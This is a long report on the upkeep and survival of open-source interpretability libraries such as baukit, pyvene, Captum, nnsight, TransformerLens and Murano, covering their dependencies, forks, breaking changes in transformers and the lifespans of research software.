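The best evidence that baukit kept working after its last commit is the speed test by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who ran it successfully on Llama 3.1 8B. Meta released that model in July 2024, five months after baukit last changed. Trace needs only a layer's name and PyTorch's hooks, which have been stable for years.

Research code written with baukit may not be equally safe, however. baukit passes on whatever a layer returns, so old scripts that edit `output[0]` could go wrong unnoticed, just like those written for nnsight. baukit had four open issues in January 2025, too few to suggest widespread breakage, although users may not bother to report problems to a project that looks inactive.

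pyvene has more that can go wrong, because it keeps maps of the parts of many model families and depends on particular versions of other packages. Ecosyste.ms' *stanfordnlp/pyvene issues and pull requests* shows several updates to those requirements in 2024, including two for transformers. Its developers also added new models one by one, among them OLMo and Gemma 2. Users can get around a missing model by writing out the location of a layer themselves, so a new model family doesn't always need a new release.

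Some of the failures came from pyvene's own updates. Version 0.1.2 added an option called `use_cache`, and a user soon reported that RoBERTa models stopped with an error because they didn't accept it. The developers made several fixes over the following weeks. The 180-day rule can't account for failures like this, which would not have occurred if the library had been left unchanged.

Saved interventions are also at risk. In August 2024, users reported in GitHub's *Cannot load trained model anymore* (2024) that pyreft could no longer load models they had trained. Wu tested the latest code of pyreft and pyvene together, and the next day two new versions of pyvene, which may well have contained the repair, came out 27 minutes apart. In February 2025, pyreft released a "breaking change fix" one day after a new version of pyvene, according to SourceForge (2025). Because the two packages have the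 same developers, it was easy to repair both at once. If those developers stop maintaining them, a similar fault could leave people with trained files they can't open.

By December 2024 some questions were already going unanswered, including one from two months earlier about what pyvene's text generation actually did. The library had 16 open issues in January 2025 and 17 a year later. None of these records shows a newer version of PyTorch or transformers breaking version 0.1.8, but users can't count on a prompt fix if one does.

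### Ideas that outlast the code

ITI is an example of a method that survived a change of library. Its first implementation used baukit, the current one uses pyvene, and IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* describes another in IBM's toolkit for steering language models. A new implementation needs only the procedure, which is to train a small classifier on each attention head to tell true statements from false ones, select the heads with the most accurate classifiers, and shift their activations.

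It is harder to say whether other libraries adopted the designs of baukit and pyvene. Like baukit, nnsight puts experiments inside a `with` block, and it even has a method called `trace`. Bau's involvement in both libraries makes some influence likely, but nnsight's developers say they chose `with` blocks because they are easier to use and read.

pyvene's configurations carried over directly to pyreft, but there is little sign of other laboratories copying them. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, discusses pyvene's design and chooses a different one for Penzai, a toolkit for models written in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. In Penzai, a researcher changes a model by inserting new layers into it, so the modified model is itself the record of the experiment. Johnson complains that every library has its own way of locating activations. A pyvene configuration has this limitation too,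 because other libraries don't understand its names for layers and interventions.

In mid-2024, Wu proposed a first change to let pyvene run experiments on NDIF, the service behind nnsight. Pyvene would have kept its way of describing interventions, while another group, which had funding, ran the large models.

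## Captum: a library maintained by a company

Captum is the oldest of the six libraries and the only one that a large company maintains. Facebook, now Meta, released it in 2019, and its employees still write nearly all the code. New versions come out roughly once a year. At least one automated service has rated the project inactive for that reason, although its developers were still changing the code that week.

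### What Captum calculates

Captum's main purpose is attribution, which means scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output. If a model rejects a loan application, for instance, Captum can estimate how much the applicant's income and age each mattered. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe two families of methods in *Captum*. Gradient-based methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each input, while perturbation-based methods change or remove inputs and measure the effect. Both work on images, text, audio and video.

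One of the central methods is integrated gradients. A plain gradient shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in an input, which can be misleading. A model that is already certain may barely respond to small changes in the very feature that convinced it. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradients along the way:

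IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, F is the model's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Suppose a model multiplies two numbers, so F = x₁x₂, and the input is (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5, so the score for x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The score for x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6, which is how much the output rose. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point would give 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the actual rise.

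The scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), the model's starting output is still 0, but the scores become 1.5 and 4.5. A researcher who finds that one input matters three times as much as another may be seeing an effect of the baseline.

Captum estimates the integral from a limited number of points and reports how far the scores are from the correct total. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* gives an example with a tiny network, where this error is less than a millionth. In one of the two test cases, the first input scores zero. According to the page, this means the input made no contribution, but a later calculation shows that it raised the output by about 1.3 through one hidden neuron, so it must have lowered the output by the same amount through the others. One reason researchers look inside the model is that an input score doesn't show this kind of cancellation.

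Captum also has versions of its methods that score the neurons and layers inside a model, and it can estimate which training examples influenced a prediction. Unlike nnsight and pyvene, it mostly produces scores.

### From image models to language models

piwheels' *captum* lists 12 releases since 3 September 2019. Eight came out in the first two and a half years and four in the four years after that. These are the main ones since 2021:

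| Version | Released | Days since previous release | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4.0 | 7 July 2021 | 166 | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| 0.5.0 | 3 March 2022 | 121 | Scores for training examples |
| 0.6.0 | 27 December 2022 | 299 | Stochastic gates, for finding inputs a model can do without |
| 0.7.0 | 5 December 2023 | 343 | Attribution for language models |
| 0.8.0 | 27 March 2025 | 478 | More methods for language models and training data |
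| 0.9.0 | 17 April 2026 | 386 | Visualisation tool removed |

Outside researchers have sometimes helped with larger additions to Captum. For example, Meta AI developed the library's version of layer-wise relevance propagation with the Technical University of Berlin (Meta AI, 2021). This method starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn.

Version 0.7.0 came with a paper, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023). The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* include an example prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, whose interests the model must predict. The user marks five parts of the prompt (name, city, state, job and pronoun) and supplies an alternative for each, such as "Sarah" for "Dave". Captum then swaps the parts in random orders and averages how much each swap changes the likelihood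 of the model's response.

This is easier to interpret than a score for every token, but some of the intermediate prompts are strange. One puts Palm Coast in Washington state, and another uses "his" for Sarah. The score for the city may partly reflect the model's response to a place that doesn't exist.

### Who writes the code

Ecosyste.ms counted 127 committers to Captum in 2025, some of them twice. The 30 most active entries account for 1,068 commits. About 97% of those came from people who co-wrote the 2020 paper at Facebook or appear to have Meta email addresses. This share is an estimate because the site hides most of each address. None of the remaining committers made more than four commits.

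Work on Captum is well spread within the company. Ecosyste.ms gave the library a development distribution score of 0.71 in 2025, compared with 0.27 for pyvene. The top committer, Vivek Miglani, appears under two addresses, and merging them would lower Captum's score to about 0.67. But the score doesn't account for committers sharing an employer. Counting Meta as a single committer would bring it below 0.3, and probably much lower.

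Meta has evidently brought in new people. Of the 15 accounts with the most pull requests in the 2025 record, only Miglani's seems to belong to one of the 2020 paper's 11 authors. Since Miglani was also the most active of the 15, Captum hasn't yet gone through a complete change of developers.

Many changes pass through Meta's internal systems before a bot publishes them on GitHub. This presumably explains why Ecosyste.ms lists 637 pull requests for Captum and none as merged. A commit by aobo-y, *fix issue of long tensor in torch gather in interpretable input*, fixed a fault that made Captum's public tests fail while Meta's internal tests passed, because the internal tests used a version of PyTorch that had not yet been released. A colleague reviewed the five-line fix, and the bot published it. Meta's staff therefore find out early how changes in PyTorch will affect Captum, but their internal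 tests can miss faults that affect people using released versions.

### Slow releases and unanswered questions

In spring 2026, Snyk's *captum* page rated the library's maintenance "Inactive" because the library had not had a release in 12 months, and suggested that the project might be discontinued. The same page showed that the last commit was four days old, and version 0.9.0 came out within three weeks.

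The latest recorded update to Captum is dated 16 June 2026, in a copy of GitHub's list of Meta's PyTorch projects. If that update was a commit to the main branch, Captum still passes the 180-day test on 5 December 2026, with eight days to spare. There may well have been later commits.

Users' questions get less attention than the code. According to Ecosyste.ms, users opened 65 issues in the year to October 2024, and only eight were closed in that time. An automated check on 11 August 2025 found 30 commits in the previous 90 days but no activity on issues. By spring 2026, 225 issues were open. Some of these probably got an answer, since issues have averaged about two comments each.

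In the Captum category of the PyTorch Forums, 14 of the 29 most recent threads have no reply. In one of the 14, from November 2024, a user asks how much memory the language-model tutorial needs. Only one thread has any activity in 2026.

Meta hasn't declared Captum finished in any of these records. The package's description classed it as "Production/Stable" in September 2025, but in 2026 the main text of the *Overview* in its documentation was still "TODO: Add content here".

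Meta retired one part of the library, Captum Insights, a web tool for exploring results. It was one of the features highlighted in the 2020 paper. The developers announced the removal with version 0.8.0 and deleted the code in February 2026, which temporarily broke PyTorch's own Captum tutorial. There was good reason to remove it, since the web interface relied on more than 1,400 JavaScript packages, which were probably the source of most of the 138 known vulnerabilities found in the August 2025 check. Anyone who needs the tool can still install version 0.8.0.

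### What Meta's backing is worth

Captum has had paid developers for seven years, longer than any of the other five libraries. The August 2025 check found that every recent change had been reviewed. Captum's developers don't have to seek donations every few months the way Meyer did for TransformerLens.

Captum's weakness is that one company decides how much of its maintenance continues. Its place in the PyTorch ecosystem offers less protection than it might seem to. PyTorch belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation's hosted projects transfer their assets to the Linux Foundation and adopt open governance, which makes them less dependent on a single company. The foundation's review of 2025 names PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray as hosted projects, but not Captum.

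Captum seems to have moved the other way. Its repository was still under the main PyTorch account in early September 2025, but by October it was listed under Meta PyTorch, an account called pytorch-labs until that August (ZainRizvi, 2025). PyTorch's core maintainers had discussed handing the main account to the foundation, and planned to label each public project in it with a company's name. Captum's move may have been part of that reorganization. It changed nothing for users, but it makes clear that Captum is Meta's project.

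Captum's permissive licence would allow others to maintain it if Meta stopped. Users of SHAP, another attribution library, started a fork when its maintenance lapsed. But hardly anyone outside Meta has written much of Captum's code, so new maintainers would have to learn it first.

### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to code and benchmark results, shows the risk of relying on Meta. It started in 2018 and joined Facebook AI in 2019, promising to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". It disappeared in mid-2025. In *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) attribute this to a mismatch between the upkeep the site needed and Meta's priorities.

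Much of the information, including old benchmark tables and links to independent implementations, cannot be fully recovered. Volunteers had contributed many of those links, so they weren't in the papers. Hugging Face announced that it would continue the project, but it accepts results only for models that are public on its site.

Popularity didn't protect Papers with Code, and it might not protect Captum either. But users would lose much less if Meta dropped Captum, because installed copies of a library keep running, unlike a website that its owner has switched off. Hundreds of forks also contain the full code and its history. The damage would come later, as PyTorch changed and nobody adapted Captum to it.

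Meta also has a stronger reason to keep Captum. It created the library itself and still runs internal tests on it, which suggests that its own teams use it. That use could change without outsiders noticing, since it isn't public.

### Why newer tools seldom build on it

Ecosyste.ms' September 2025 record lists 417,572 downloads of Captum in a month. That is about five times the rate for TransformerLens in April 2026, though automated installations inflate both figures. The same record lists 51 PyPI packages that depend on Captum. One of them, transformers-interpret, offers attribution for Hugging Face models in two lines of code. It was last updated in April 2023, according to DepScope's *transformers-interpret*. Yet TransformerLens, SAELens, nnsight and pyvene all have their own ways of accessing activations.

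The most likely reason is that Captum does a different job. Tools for tracing how a model works need access to any activation. Captum also attaches hooks, but each of its methods uses them to calculate a particular score. Someone building an SAE trainer on top of Captum would still have to write the code that collects activations. When Nanda complained in 2022 about the lack of tools for looking inside language models, Captum was already three years old and could score individual neurons, so it evidently didn't meet the need.

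Developers who do want attribution can often write it themselves. Without support for batches or checks for errors, integrated gradients takes six lines:

```python
total = 0
for k in range(50):
    point = baseline + (k + 0.5) / 50 * (x - baseline)
    point.requires_grad_()
    total += torch.autograd.grad(model(point)[target], point)[0]
scores = (x - baseline) * total / 50
```

Captum's version handles many more cases and has had years of testing, so an application developer is probably better off with it. A researcher who already has the activations and needs only one method may prefer six lines of code that are easy to modify.

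The slow releases probably also discourage some developers from depending on Captum. A new interpretability tool may change every week, but if it needs a fix in Captum, its developers could wait a year for the next release. Individual users can install the latest code from GitHub in the meantime, but a package on PyPI can't require it, because PyPI rejects packages whose requirements point directly to a GitHub repository.

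## Which packages depend on which, and what forks show

Some interpretability libraries build on others, even across laboratories, but the dependency chains are short. The two longest on record both start at Murano, a framework from August 2026. One runs through nnterp to nnsight, and the other, which is optional, runs through SAELens to TransformerLens. Both lead to Hugging Face's transformers package and to PyTorch, so a change in either can affect almost every tool in the field.

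### How an index builds the graph

The developers of a Python package list the other packages it needs in a file, usually `pyproject.toml`. For saev, a package that trains SAEs on image models, Ecosyste.ms' *saev* shows 12 entries, including these four:

```
beartype >=0.19.0
torch >=2.5.0
transformer-lens >=1.2.2
transformers >=4.45.2
```

An index draws an arrow from each package to every package on its dependency list. Following the arrows backwards from TransformerLens gives its dependents, including saev.

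An installer has to find versions that suit every package at once. saev needs version 0.19 or later of beartype, a small package that checks data types. TransformerLens 1.16.0 needs a version below 0.15, according to Ecosyste.ms, so no version of beartype suits both. However, saev accepts any TransformerLens from 1.2.2 onwards, so the installer can look for another version without the conflict.

Package indexes sometimes mislabel required dependencies as optional. Ecosyste.ms lists PyTorch as optional for TransformerLens 1.16.0, although the library can't run without it. The developers declared PyTorch on one line for Linux and on another for other operating systems, and the index seems to treat any dependency with a condition as optional. A dependency graph that excludes optional dependencies would therefore omit the link from TransformerLens to PyTorch.

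Dependency counts are also inexact. DepScope gives 22 for TransformerLens 3.1.0 but lists numpy twice. Ecosyste.ms gives 256 for Alan Cooney's old fork of the same library, probably because it also counts indirect dependencies and automated testing tools.

### From Murano to PyTorch

Each interpretability library has its own names for the parts of a model and its own format for results, so a researcher who combines several has to translate between them. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that does much of this translation. The researcher lists the steps of an experiment in order, such as recording activations, finding the parts that matter and changing them. Each step saves its results under a name that later steps can look up.

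Murano also has a common notation for locations in a model. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query (one of the inputs to attention) of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. So far, only one of Murano's operations accepts the query part.

Murano runs models with nnterp, which Dumas (2025) describes as a lightweight wrapper around nnsight that gives modules the same names across models. GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`, much as they become `blocks` in TransformerLens. When nnterp loads a model, it also checks, for instance, whether activations have the expected shape and whether changing them affects the output.

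For SAEs, Murano uses SAELens, but only as an optional extra. In the following graph, `-->` marks a package needed for ordinary use and `..>` an optional one:

```
Murano  --> nnterp  --> nnsight --> transformers --> PyTorch
Murano  ..> SAELens --> TransformerLens --> transformers
SAELens --> transformers
saev    --> TransformerLens
saev    --> transformers
pyreft  --> pyvene  --> transformers
```

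Most of these packages also depend directly on PyTorch, but the graph leaves out those arrows. The arrow from nnsight to transformers applies to work on Hugging Face's language models, since nnsight can wrap any PyTorch model, according to its PyPI page. DepScope lists 14 dependencies for SAELens 6.43.0 (May 2026), but PyTorch isn't among them, so SAELens apparently relies on TransformerLens to bring it in.

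A direct dependent is one arrow away from a package, while an indirect dependent reaches it only through other packages. Counting both in this small graph gives:

| Package | Direct dependents | Indirect dependents | Added by the optional link |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | nnterp | Murano | None |
| SAELens | None | None | Murano |
| TransformerLens | SAELens, saev | None | Murano |
| transformers | nnsight, TransformerLens, SAELens, saev, pyvene | nnterp, Murano, pyreft | None |

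TransformerLens has two dependents, or three if the optional link is included. The transformers package has eight either way, because Murano already depends on it through nnterp. The saev package depends on transformers by two routes but is counted once.

A full graph would have more arrows. For example, interp-lab has optional links to nnsight, SAELens and TransformerLens. The PyPI page for InterpLens, another new tool, describes it as a debugger "for PyTorch & TransformerLens", but a description is weaker evidence than a declared dependency, so it isn't in the graph.

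### How well the chain works

Murano comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt, nnterp from a researcher in France, and nnsight from Northeastern University. The required links among these packages connect different laboratories, so they satisfy the first test of accumulation. They are better evidence than pyreft's link to pyvene, because one group wrote both pyreft and pyvene.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the whole chain by repeating two published studies. One had found a direction in the activations of Llama 2 13B that separates true statements from false ones. Adding this direction to false statements should make the model more likely to call them true. Doing so closed 0.85 of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements in the original study, and 0.88 with Murano. Subtracting the direction from true statements gave 0.97 originally and 0.98 with Murano.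 The accuracy of some related classifiers differed more, by up to 10.5 percentage points.

The other study had identified the attention heads that help GPT-2 work out who receives something. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John are in a shop and John hands over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Murano found that the same three heads contributed most to the right answer and the same two worked most strongly against it. A follow-up test on the three contributors agreed with the original study for two but gave the opposite result for the third.

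Three layers of other people's code can give roughly the published answers. Murano saves little typing, though. The main step of the truth experiment took 10 statements with Murano and 14 with nnsight alone. Murano is probably more useful in experiments that use several libraries, where converting results between them is tedious and error-prone. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test whether researchers finish such work faster or make fewer mistakes with it.

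nnterp depends on nnsight, and Butanium, the GitHub account that owns nnterp's repository, has also repaired nnsight's vLLM support. In April 2026, a copy of NDIF's GitHub page listed nnterp among the team's tools. TransformerLens has also directed users to a package that depends on it. Its 2024 README, which Ecosyste.ms keeps, recommended SAELens for training SAEs.

A dependency chain can still break if any package in it stops working. nnterp's paper has a single author, and Murano can currently run models only through nnterp. The Darmstadt team left room in the design for alternatives, but that part of the code still assumes that models behave as they do in nnsight. If nnterp stopped working, the team could probably take over its code or call nnsight directly, because nnterp is a thin wrapper, but replacing nnsight would be much harder.

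### Counting dependents outside the small graph

The available counts are old, and they come from different dates:

| Library | Dependent packages | Dependent repositories | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 51 | 312 | September 2025 |
| nnsight | 2 | 1 | June 2024 |
| pyvene | 1 | No count | About April 2025 |
| TransformerLens | No count | More than 500 | 2025, from a supporter on Manifund |
| SAELens | No count | No count | |
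| baukit | Not on PyPI | No count | |

The figures for Captum, nnsight and pyvene come from Ecosyste.ms. pyvene's one dependent is presumably pyreft. The nnsight figures predate both nnterp's paper and Murano, so they are certainly too low now. Captum has by far the most dependent packages, but it has been available since 2019 and many of its users build ordinary applications, so its lead is a poor measure of how much interpretability tools build on one another.

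The number of dependent repositories also varies with which repositories an index covers. A French government copy of Ecosyste.ms lists the same 51 dependent packages for Captum but only two dependent repositories, both from French public bodies, so it evidently covers far fewer repositories. The main index's count of 312 must also be incomplete, because no index can include private code or code outside the sites it covers.

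Much research use never appears in a list of requirements. TransformerLens' main demonstration is a notebook whose first step installs the library directly from GitHub. An index that reads only requirement files will miss anyone who copies the notebook for an experiment. It will also miss students on the ARENA course, who may write a lot of TransformerLens code without publishing a package. *nnsight API*, the PyPI page for an early release of nnsight, also gave instructions to install from GitHub, even though the package was on PyPI. Users can install baukit only from GitHub.

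Copied code, such as the early copies of dictionary_learning inside other projects, is even harder to trace, because an index could find it only by comparing code.

Downloads have the opposite problem, because dependencies inflate them. DepScope counted 19,350 weekly downloads of TransformerLens on 30 April 2026 and 18,241 of SAELens a day later. Installing SAELens on a new machine also downloads TransformerLens, so in principle most of the TransformerLens downloads could come from people or automatic tests installing SAELens. The true share is probably lower, since some machines already have a copy and some programs download every package separately. But the two figures shouldn't be added as if they counted separate users.

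### How one change upstream reaches many libraries

The transformers package is much larger than any library in this report that is built on it. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) reports that it has a million lines of Python and more than 400 model architectures, and that tens of thousands of other projects rely on it. A small team maintains it with help from hundreds of contributors.

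That team deliberately keeps all the main code for a model in one file, even if this means repeating code. One short function for encoding word positions appears in more than 70 files. This layout is convenient for reading a single model from top to bottom, but it also lets models keep their own names and internal structure, which nnterp and TransformerLens then have to reconcile.

Hugging Face also has a rule against breaking public interfaces, the parts of a package that users are supposed to call. Interpretability libraries often rely on code outside these interfaces. For example, a hook on layer 5 relies on what that layer passes to layer 6, which Hugging Face's developers may reasonably regard as an internal detail they can change.

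According to Dumas, the change came in version 4.54 of transformers. Before then, a layer in a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple with the activations first. Since 4.54 it has returned the activations alone, so old code that takes item 0 has the same problem as the old nnsight scripts that use `output[0]`. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. In nnterp, `layers_output[5]` gives the activations in either case.

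The original TransformerLens design was safe from this particular change because it ran its own code. TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code, so its maintainers now have to watch for such changes as well.

### Version 5 of transformers

In January 2026, Hugging Face released version 5, the first major version in five years. *Transformers v5 release notes* lists dozens of incompatible changes. It doesn't discuss interpretability libraries, but several of the changes affect what they do:

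| Change | Code at risk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Models load at the precision in which they were saved, instead of always at 32 bits | Anything that loads a model without choosing a precision | Slightly different numbers |
| The base for rotary position encoding moved to a new setting | Code that copies a model's settings, as TransformerLens' original design does | An error |
| Built-in masking and pruning of attention heads removed | Experiments that used them to switch heads off | An error, or a mask with no effect |
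| Loading can merge or split layers | Hooks attached by the name of a layer | An error if the layer no longer exists |

The first change is the easiest to overlook. Many models are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so an activation of 2.005 becomes 2. This rounding rarely affects the text a model produces, but it could matter to a researcher who subtracts two nearly equal activations. Requesting 32-bit precision when loading the model fixes this.

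Users could also fail to notice that version 5 removed head masks. Its models accept extra arguments, so an old script that passes a mask might run normally with every head still switched on. The release notes recommend version 4 to people who need the old feature. The obvious alternative is to switch heads off with a hook, which all the intervention libraries can do.

The developers of these libraries can adapt their code to the new version or pin transformers, which means restricting users to versions known to work. Pinning is quick and keeps old features working, but it prevents users from loading models that need a newer version and makes conflicts like the one over beartype more likely.

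TransformerLens 3.0 and several versions of nnsight came out after version 5 of transformers, so their developers had a chance to adapt to it. pyvene 0.1.8, which requires both PyTorch and transformers according to DepScope, came out eight months before version 5, and no newer release had appeared by November 2026. baukit hasn't changed since 2024. If version 5 breaks something in pyvene or baukit, users will have to pin an earlier version of transformers themselves.

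To restore an old experiment, a researcher needs the original version of every package it used, including those installed only as dependencies of other packages. TransformerLens 1.16.0, for example, requires transformers 4.37.2 or later and sets no upper limit, so specifying only the TransformerLens version today could install transformers 5 with it.

### A new version every two weeks

Hugging Face announced that it would release minor versions of transformers every week instead of every five weeks, but the actual pace has been slower than weekly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 5.22.0 to 29 October, which works out to one minor version every 12 to 14 days since January. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) dates the latest recorded version, 5.22.2, to 6 November.

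Frequent releases help researchers who want to study a new model straight away, especially with a library that wraps Hugging Face's code, but they also mean that code can change more often. Version 5.21.0, a minor version, contained four changes that its developers labelled as breaking, two of which concerned running models across several GPUs.

The same version of transformers raised the minimum Python version to 3.11, while nnsight 0.8.4 still supports 3.10. Two researchers could therefore install nnsight 0.8.4 on the same day and get different versions of transformers if one uses Python 3.10 and the other uses a newer version.

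Large dependents can expect help when a release breaks them. Version 5.21.0 stopped some models from loading in vLLM, and three days later Hugging Face published a patch and apologised in the release notes. A small interpretability library may have to find and report the fault itself before it gets help. nnterp's automatic checks can find such faults with little effort, and other libraries could copy them.

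### What happens when a dependency is abandoned

PyTorch and transformers change too often for some libraries that depend on them to keep up, but neither is likely to be abandoned soon. A small package in the middle of a dependency chain is at greater risk. Evidence of how its dependents might respond comes from npm, the main index for JavaScript packages. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025) found that abandonment was common even among widely used packages. Many projects that depended on an abandoned package did nothing about it, but projects removed such packages significantly faster when the maintainers had announced the abandonment.

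Doing nothing can be sensible if the package still works, and is to be expected from code written for a single paper. It is riskier for a package like Murano, whose users expect it to work with new models. The finding about announcements also applies well to this field. Nobody has declared baukit or tuned-lens finished, so a developer who depends on either has to guess from commit dates whether it is still maintained. The maintainers could make this clear in a few minutes by adding a sentence to the README or setting GitHub's archived flag.

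### Why most forks don't show a split

Many forks are left over from changes proposed to the original library. Cooney's fork of TransformerLens, for example, has no stars, but Cooney was an early contributor whose changes went into the main library.

Other forks are snapshots. One personal fork of SAELens has one star, and its README still names only Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers, although the original project has since added two more. Nothing on the fork's front page suggests that its owner wanted to compete with the original.

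If forks mainly reflected disagreements, their number wouldn't follow a project's popularity very closely. For four of the five libraries below, it does:

| Library | Date | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | September 2025 | 5,388 | 541 | 10 |
| pyvene | September 2025 | 800 | 90 | 11 |
| tuned-lens | August 2025 | 512 | 57 | 11 |
| nnsight | April 2026 | 891 | 84 | 9 |
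| TransformerLens | September 2024 | 1,418 | 273 | 19 |

The figures for pyvene and tuned-lens are from Ecosyste.ms, and those for TransformerLens are from Snyk. TransformerLens has about twice as many forks relative to its popularity as the others. The most likely reason is that many outsiders wrote code for it, often to add a model. It had 90 contributors by then, compared with 17 for pyvene in 2025. Its forks had roughly doubled to 557 by April 2026, but that total doesn't show whether any of them had become a separate project.

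Forks are no better as a measure of dependence. tuned-lens has 57 of them, and no package on PyPI requires it.

### A fork that stayed separate and one that returned

saev is a real hard fork. PyPI's *saev* gives its origin: Samuel Stevens of Ohio State University forked it from HugoFry, who had forked it from Joseph Bloom. Bloom's code was an early form of what became SAELens, and the successive owners show up in saev's history. Ecosyste.ms counts 497 commits, probably as of late 2025:

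- Bloom made 69 under two names, and two other people made nine.
- HugoFry made 102.
- Stevens made 317, including every commit in the most recent year counted.

This history makes the development distribution score, the usual measure of how widely work is spread, misleading for saev. Its overall score is 0.36 (1 − 317/497), higher than pyvene's 0.27, but its score for the latest year is 0 because the other four people had worked on earlier versions of the code, not on saev itself.

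The dependency graph doesn't show that saev and SAELens share an ancestor, because saev still lists TransformerLens as a dependency but not SAELens. Corrections to SAELens reach saev only if Stevens copies them. This fragmentation is fairly mild, because saev serves people who study image models while SAELens concentrates on language models. Stevens also built on earlier work in a way that dependent counts can't measure, starting with 180 commits that other people had made.

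In 2023, users of SHAP, the attribution library, started a community fork to collect repairs because the original was not being properly maintained. Unlike saev, the fork had its work merged back into the main project later that year, and the main project resumed regular releases. The people behind the fork wanted a maintained version of the same library, so they had good reason to rejoin once the original repository was open to them. Stevens wanted a tool for a different kind of model, and merging saev into SAELens would now mean reconciling two codebases that have been developed separately for years.

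## How long research software survives

baukit's last commit came two years after its first, and pyvene's last recorded activity came after about two years and eight months. Such spans are not unusual for machine-learning tools. In the closest available comparison, which covers tools for testing how models cope with hostile or unfamiliar inputs, half had gone quiet after roughly three years. Published estimates for research software in general run from 15 days to more than seven years, mainly because the studies count different kinds of project.

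### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Whenever researchers collect data on a group of projects, some are still active, and nobody knows how long those will last. Leaving them out would make software look shorter-lived than it is. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which uses every project for as long as there is information about it. Take five projects that started at different times:

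| Project | Age at the last observation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Inactive |
| B | 2 years | Still active |
| C | 3 years | Inactive |
| D | 4 years | Inactive |
| E | 6 years | Still active |

The estimated share of projects that survive to age t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each age, up to t, at which a project stopped. In each factor, n is the number of projects under observation just before that age and d is the number that stopped.

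- At one year, one of five projects stops, which leaves 4/5, or 80%.
- At three years, only C, D and E are under observation, and one of them stops. The estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
- At four years, one of the remaining two stops, and the estimate falls to 27%.

The median survival time is the age at which the estimate first falls to 50% or less, which here is four years. Counting only the three projects that stopped would give a median of three years.

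Project B counts as a survivor at one year, then leaves the calculation without counting as a failure. Statisticians call this censoring. The method assumes that censored projects would have lasted about as long as others of the same age.

Because E is still active, these data can't give an average lifetime. Researchers can instead calculate a restricted mean, the average time projects stay active within a fixed period. It equals the area under the curve. For the first five years, that is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.533 + 1 × 0.267 = 3.4 years.

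To compare two groups, researchers often use the hazard, the rate at which projects that are still active become inactive. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that this rate is 20% lower in one group than in the other. It doesn't mean that projects last 20% longer. If the ratio is the same at every age, the two survival curves are related by

S₁(t) = S₀(t)^HR

If half of the comparison group is still active at a given age, a hazard ratio of 0.8 implies that 0.5^0.8, or 57%, of the other group is still active at that age. A Cox model estimates many such ratios at once, each with the other factors held constant.

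### 18,247 scientific projects

The largest study is *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, by Addi Malviya Thakur and five colleagues. They began with 131 million public projects, as recorded in spring 2023, and kept those that had:

- at least 10 files and more than 300 commits
- at least three people who had made commits
- more than six consecutive months with activity
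- a last commit after November 2018
- code in a recognisable programming language

About 430,000 projects passed the initial screening. The team then used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to identify scientific software from the projects' README files and sort it by field and purpose. The resulting collection, SciCat, contains 18,247 projects. The team counted 11,631 of them as abandoned because they had no commits in the last six months of the data.

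Within a 15-year period, the average project stayed active for 6.44 years. Mathematics had the longest average, at 7.91 years, and computer science the shortest, at 5.74. Shape of Code's *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025) reanalyses the same data and estimates how long it takes for half of the projects to stop. Both sets of figures depend strongly on what the software is for:

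| Purpose | Mean years active, out of 15 | Half-life in years | Share with at least one dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure for many fields | 7.44 | about 6 | 37% |
| Tools for one field | 6.52 | about 4.5 | 26% |
| Code for one publication | 3.94 | just over 2 | 11% |

The means are longer than the half-lives because a minority of projects last a very long time. The real differences between the rows may be larger than they appear, because GPT-4 made mistakes in sorting the projects, and such mistakes usually make groups look more alike. In a check of 468 projects, human raters agreed with only 60% of its "infrastructure" labels.

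The published version, *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, gives the hazard ratios. The last column below converts each one with the formula above:

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Share still active when the comparison group is at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, compared with code for one publication | 0.55 | 68% |
| Tool for one field, compared with code for one publication | 0.66 | 63% |
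| More downstream dependents | 0.78 | 58% |
| More core authors | 0.80 | 57% |
| A core author with a US government address | 0.86 | 55% |
| Scientific, compared with other software | 0.92 | 53% |
| A core author with a university address | 1.08 | 47% |
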